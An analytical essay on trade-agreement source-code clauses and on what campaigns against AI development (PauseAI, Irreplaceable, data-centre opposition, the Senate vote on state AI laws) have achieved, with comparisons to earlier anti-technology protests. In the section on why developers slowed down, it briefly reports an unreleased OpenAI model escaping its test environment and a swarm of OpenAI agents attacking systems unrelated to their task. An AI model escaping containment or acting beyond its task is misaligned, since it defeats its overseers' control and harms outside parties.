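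The agreement's legal status is also in dispute. The WTO's director-general agreed to receive the acceptances. In July, India and Pakistan asked what authority she had to do so without a consensus among members. Brazil and the United States also questioned the arrangement, and the United States insisted that this "is not a WTO agreement" (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)). Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand law professor who opposes the agreement, told Kanth that it set a precedent for adopting such deals by the back door.

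If Kelsey is right, a group of governments could later agree on a source-code clause in the same way, and India's refusal would not stop them. The agreement also allows its parties to return to the subjects they left out, and technology companies have asked them to do so, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). But the parties can adopt an amendment only by consensus, so opponents of a source-code clause would need just one party to object. A new obligation would also bind only the parties that accepted it.

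### The same clauses in other agreements

The American reversal did not affect treaties already in force. The USMCA still has all three clauses, and the United States and Japan have a similar agreement. The eleven countries that revived the TPP without the United States kept its source-code clause, which covers only mass-market software and does not apply to critical infrastructure.

The second Trump administration has also obtained such promises directly from individual governments. In October 2025 Malaysia signed an agreement that bars it from requiring American companies to provide access to source code as a condition of doing business there. It also promised to allow data to move across its borders and not to impose digital taxes that discriminate against American companies. The source-code promise binds only Malaysia. Malaysia had a strong reason to accept because the United States was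 charging high tariffs on its exports. A campaign in Kuala Lumpur would have had to persuade the government to risk those exports to keep a software-inspection power it might never use.

The USMCA came up for a joint review in 2026. BSA and other industry groups want to keep or strengthen its digital clauses, and Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* accuses them of wanting to "double down". According to ICPA, neither the American nor the Mexican government had published a full proposal for the digital chapter by July.

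Opponents of the clauses are in a weaker position in this review than they were at the WTO. There the source-code clause was only a proposal, and it failed when the United States stopped supporting it. In the USMCA it is already law, so campaigners would have to persuade all three governments to remove or narrow it, although any one of them could refuse to strengthen it.

### What campaigners gain by blocking a clause

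Blocking a source-code clause leaves a government free to demand the code, but the government still has to pass a law to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 20% chance of adopting a law that gives inspectors access to a model's code, and that a trade clause would deter it half the time. Blocking the clause then raises the chance of such a law from 10% to 20%. The benefit therefore depends mostly on whether anyone wants to regulate. Tai's office said in 2023 that it was making room for Congress, but three years later the main American commitments on frontier AI are voluntary.

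Even without a treaty clause restricting inspections, a government may hesitate to inspect American AI models, because the United States can threaten tariffs over a foreign law it dislikes, whether or not the law breaks a treaty. A clause makes the threat look more legitimate and also binds later governments, so removing it helps. But a small country that depends on American trade would still be cautious.

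None of this slows AI development directly. American companies trained and sold their models while the WTO had no source-code rule, and they would have done the same with one. A localisation law could even lead companies to build more data centres, if they had to put them in countries they would otherwise have served from abroad. Campaigners who want audits therefore have good reason to oppose or narrow these clauses, but those who want to halt frontier AI would gain very little from doing so.

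## What campaigns against AI development have achieved

Since 2023 a growing number of groups have tried to slow or stop AI development. They have delayed data centres and helped to defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, but no campaign has yet made a company stop building frontier models. Two developers slowed their own training in 2026, but mostly for reasons that came from inside the industry.

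### The groups and their demands

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe. It lobbies politicians and holds small demonstrations in several countries. Other activists protest at industry events. About two dozen people attended a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside a software conference in San Francisco on 17 September 2026, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

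Some campaigns have collected signatures before trying to organise large protests. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

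That autumn Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, began collecting pledges to march on Washington. The march will take place only if 100,000 people promise to come. This condition keeps supporters from travelling to a march too small to impress Congress, but it also means that nothing happens until enough people pledge.

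The broadest campaign is Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions launched in August 2026. It wants a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress can set rules. On 20 October it organised walkouts in 50 American cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the young climate activists of the Sunrise Movement, and Public Citizen, which fought NAFTA and the MAI.

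Unions and artists have won more by bargaining over how companies use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their new contract stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI. The writers had leverage because the studios needed their labour. In Britain, musicians and authors opposed a government plan to let companies train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out, and in March 2026 ministers said they no longer preferred that plan. Neither result prevents anyone from building a more powerful model.

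### Data centres stopped, delayed and moved

Local opposition to data centres has had the most measurable effects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, used public sources to track American projects that met organised resistance. It counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, then another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. The energy news outlet Heatmap found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

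These totals probably overstate what the opponents achieved. A delayed project counts at its full announced value even if construction starts a few months later. A developer may also cancel a project for lack of power or customers after residents have objected to it. According to the Rystad forecast described earlier, over half of the announced data centre capacity may never be built anyway. The rapid increase from 2024 to 2025 is harder to dismiss, although developers were also proposing many more projects.

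Some developers kept pursuing their projects after local opposition. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre known as Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and redesigned the buildings to need much less water. That October Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the same part of the state.

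A moratorium covers every project in an area, so a developer has to move further away to avoid it. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and several American counties have passed similar measures. In April 2026 Maine's legislature approved what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill.

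Most of these residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, which companies can address without building less. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising other customers' bills. Local campaigns have therefore changed projects as well as blocking them, but a cleaner and quieter data centre can still train the same models.

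### The vote on state AI laws

The clearest legislative success came in Congress, which must also approve trade agreements. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

Child-safety groups, unions, musicians, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn was a Republican senator from Tennessee, whose music industry wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices. She first negotiated a five-year version of the ban, abandoned it within about a day after supporters of both parties objected, and then led the effort to remove the ban. The behaviour of wavering politicians like Blackburn can reveal a campaign's influence, and this campaign probably made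 a real difference, though the governors also had their own reasons to protect state powers. The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition, because even the ban's main sponsor voted to remove it once it was going to lose.

Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried again late in 2025 but failed to attach one to a defence bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order cannot repeal those laws, but it can make them expensive for states to defend.

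By late 2026 the debate was over whether Congress should combine a ban on state AI laws with federal safety rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had publicly opposed the 2025 ban, argues in an essay quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agrees, but notes that the new proposals at least offer something in return for limiting the states. This could make them harder to defeat, because groups that wanted federal rules might accept weaker state powers to get them, much as several environmental groups came to support NAFTA because of its side agreements.

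### Why two developers slowed down

OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment (Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 12 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic then postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

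The October walkout came too late to explain the first two events. Groups such as PauseAI had been asking for a pause since 2023, but Amodei did not credit them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones.

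The chief executive of an AI company has little reason to credit people who want to shut it down, so his silence about them is weak evidence that they had no influence. Berkowitz suggests that slowing down voluntarily may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Midterm elections were seven weeks away, and on 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Campaigners may have contributed to this political pressure, but the companies' own accidents and warnings probably contributed more.

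Employees seem to have had more influence than outside groups. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the executives' agreement followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of the threat to humanity.

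A developer needs its researchers' work every day, so researchers have leverage that protesters lack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He is defending his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. This leverage would weaken if AI systems took over most of the research, because companies would lose less when employees left.

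The companies have also agreed to far less than campaigners want. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The outside campaigns probably had little direct effect on either slowdown.

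### What people tell pollsters and what they do

Far more people agree with the campaigners than join them. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at all or wanted development to wait until scientists had proved it safe. The institute was campaigning for that position, which is a reason for caution about the result. But the Pew Research Center, which was not campaigning for it, found in June 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while only 10% were more excited than concerned.

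Answering a survey question takes little effort. If each of the 50 sites in Irreplaceable's walkout had drawn the two dozen people who came to OpenAI's office, the total would have been about 1,200. Other sites may have drawn more, but protests against ACTA drew more than 25,000 people in Germany on one day. In a 2023 survey, fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. Equally few named Medicare or Social Security, which are politically risky to cut, so an issue can matter to voters even when few name it as the most important. A better survey would ask whether people had changed their vote, given money or called a representative because of AI.

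Local campaigns against data centres have had more effect, partly because attending a planning meeting takes more effort than answering a poll. The people who attend can also see what they are opposing, and the officials who decide live nearby.

### Earlier campaigns against technologies

Campaigns against other technologies are in one respect a better guide to AI than campaigns against treaties, because companies and laboratories usually continue developing a technology unless somebody stops them. In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests, looked for cases in which protesters had restrained a technology. The paper covers six technologies, with two to five hours of research on each. A separate study of genetically modified (GM) crops was much more thorough, with 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians.

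Harrison estimated how much protest raised the probability of each outcome. For example, if a government had a 40% chance of banning something without protests and a 70% chance with them, the effect would be 30 percentage points. Harrison's estimates for GM crops, nuclear weapons and geoengineering follow.

| Target | Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | Governments stopped approving new ones by 1999 | 30–50 |
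| SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | Harvard's advisory committee put a test flight on hold | 30–60 |
| SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | The researchers cancelled it in 2012 | 10–30 |
| American nuclear weapons | President Reagan moved towards a freeze in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| American and Soviet nuclear weapons | The two governments signed later arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan | The government gave them up by 1995 | 5–15 |
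| Sweden's nuclear weapons programme | The government abandoned it by 1968 | 1–15 |

Harrison found a stronger case that activists stopped Harvard's geoengineering experiment than that they stopped SPICE's. Both experiments concerned spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people, demanded that Harvard cancel its test in northern Sweden, and the committee suspended it within weeks. Harrison concludes that their letter was probably the main reason. SPICE's organisers had already postponed their test, partly because they expected such opposition, when more than 50 NGOs began signing a letter against it. Several of the engineers had also applied for a related patent, and the chief scientist blamed that conflict of interest for the cancellation.

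Irreplaceable cites the nuclear freeze campaign as a precedent on its website, saying that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". Reagan did respond to public opinion, but Harrison's upper estimate of protest's effect on the later treaties is only 15 points.

In the comments, Jobst Heitzig pointed out that Harrison's original measure wrongly subtracted the probability of success without protests from 100%, as though the protests had made success certain. In the invented example above, that gives an effect of 60 points instead of 30. Harrison corrected the definition, but the figures are still one person's judgements after a few hours of reading. Harrison also looked for cases where protest might have worked, so the list cannot show how often protest fails. Another commenter raised the opposite problem, that people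 may forget successful campaigns because a stopped technology looks doomed in hindsight.

Mikhail Samin raised a more serious objection in the comments, arguing that none of the other campaigns had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that politicians considered so important for competition between countries. Harrison replied that biotechnology, nuclear and fossil-fuel companies also had a great deal to lose, and that some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons vital to national security. But OpenAI was worth about $30 billion when Harrison made the comparison. Investors valued it at about $1.4 trillion in late 2026, so Samin's objection has become stronger.

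Most of these technologies also needed somebody's permission. European governments had to approve a GM crop before farmers could plant it, so they could stop the crop by doing nothing. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and universities ran the geoengineering experiments. Harrison thought the best time to protest against AI might have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research. Frontier AI now belongs to companies that need no comparable approval.

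Europe's resistance to GM crops did not stop other countries from growing them. Harrison puts the area planted each year at about 0.1 million hectares in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. Europeans who disliked the crops still got most of what they wanted, because their fields and shops stayed largely free of them. A European ban on frontier AI would give its supporters much less protection if another country built a dangerous model.

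The campaigners' position has improved in one way since Harrison wrote. Harrison thought a pause unlikely because it had few political allies, and noted that AI had not yet produced a "warning shot", an alarming event such as the Fukushima nuclear accident. By the autumn of 2026 there was a Senate bill for a pause, and OpenAI's agents had caused such an event. The companies have slowed down slightly since then, but Congress has not passed the bill.

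### A broad coalition or a narrow message

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk mainly about extinction or also about jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. Irreplaceable has chosen a broad message, that AI threatens people's careers, backyards, privacy and lives. Harrison's research supports this approach. Opponents of GM food talked more about injustice than about risk, and brought together farmers, consumer groups, environmentalists and religious organisations.

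Samin wants campaigners to keep to the scientific case that AI could cause a catastrophe. He argues that if politicians respond to general anxiety, they may restrict useful products and leave dangerous research unrestricted. He also fears that the loudest activists will make claims that company experts can easily refute. The most successful campaigns of 2025 already provide some evidence for his first worry, since they protected state laws and local water supplies.

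The MAI's opponents had a very broad coalition and won. French film-makers, Canadian nationalists and Australian local governments agreed on little, but they could all demand that governments abandon the same text. The campaign against ACTA began with a narrower group of digital-rights activists and spread through one simple complaint about internet freedom. Both kinds of coalition can work when there is a single proposal to reject.

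AI development has no such proposal, so companies or politicians can satisfy each member of a broad coalition separately. A nurses' union might accept limits on the use of AI in hospitals, and residents might accept a promise about their electricity bills, leaving the others to continue without them. A shared demand for a freeze reduces this danger only if members care more about the freeze than about the concessions they could get. A broad coalition therefore seems best suited to blocking a particular data centre or bill. For a ban on superintelligence, campaigners probably need a core group that will not settle for anything else.

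Support across parties may matter more than the range of issues a campaign covers. Irreplaceable covers many complaints, but its partners, which include the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE, lean heavily to the left. The 2025 statement made a single demand and drew support from both Bannon and Rice. The Senate vote in July 2025 also depended on Republicans, just as the defeat of ACTA depended partly on receptive conservatives.

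### Whether protest makes things worse

Critics argue that these campaigns handicap the developers most willing to listen. Berkowitz reports that in September 2026 David Sacks and other technology figures warned that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. Similarly, if a town rejects a data centre, the developer may build it somewhere with dirtier electricity and weaker regulators.

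Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States could manage alone. He wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race. The plan works only if officials can tell within a few months whether China is negotiating in good faith. But it is a counterexample to the claim that anyone who favours a pause must be willing to let China win.

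Protest can also turn AI into a party issue, so that politicians oppose limits because their rivals support them. Eastman (2026) dismisses the September protests in the title of a conservative blog post, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. One hostile post is weak evidence that the protests changed anyone's mind. Sacks was wary of the companies too, and wrote that unless they slowed down voluntarily, their announcements would turn out to be a bid to shape regulation in their favour or an "election-season psyop". Campaigners can reply that staying quiet would not keep AI out of party politics, since a president who opposes strict regulation has already taken a side.

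Campaigners could hurt their own cause by alienating people who work on AI. Employees' warnings seem to have influenced AI companies more than any rally did, and blockades or personal attacks could make employees less willing to speak out. But some outside pressure may help those employees. Harrison found that public campaigns helped experts inside government who wanted limits on ozone-destroying chemicals, because the campaigns made it easier for politicians to act on the experts' advice.
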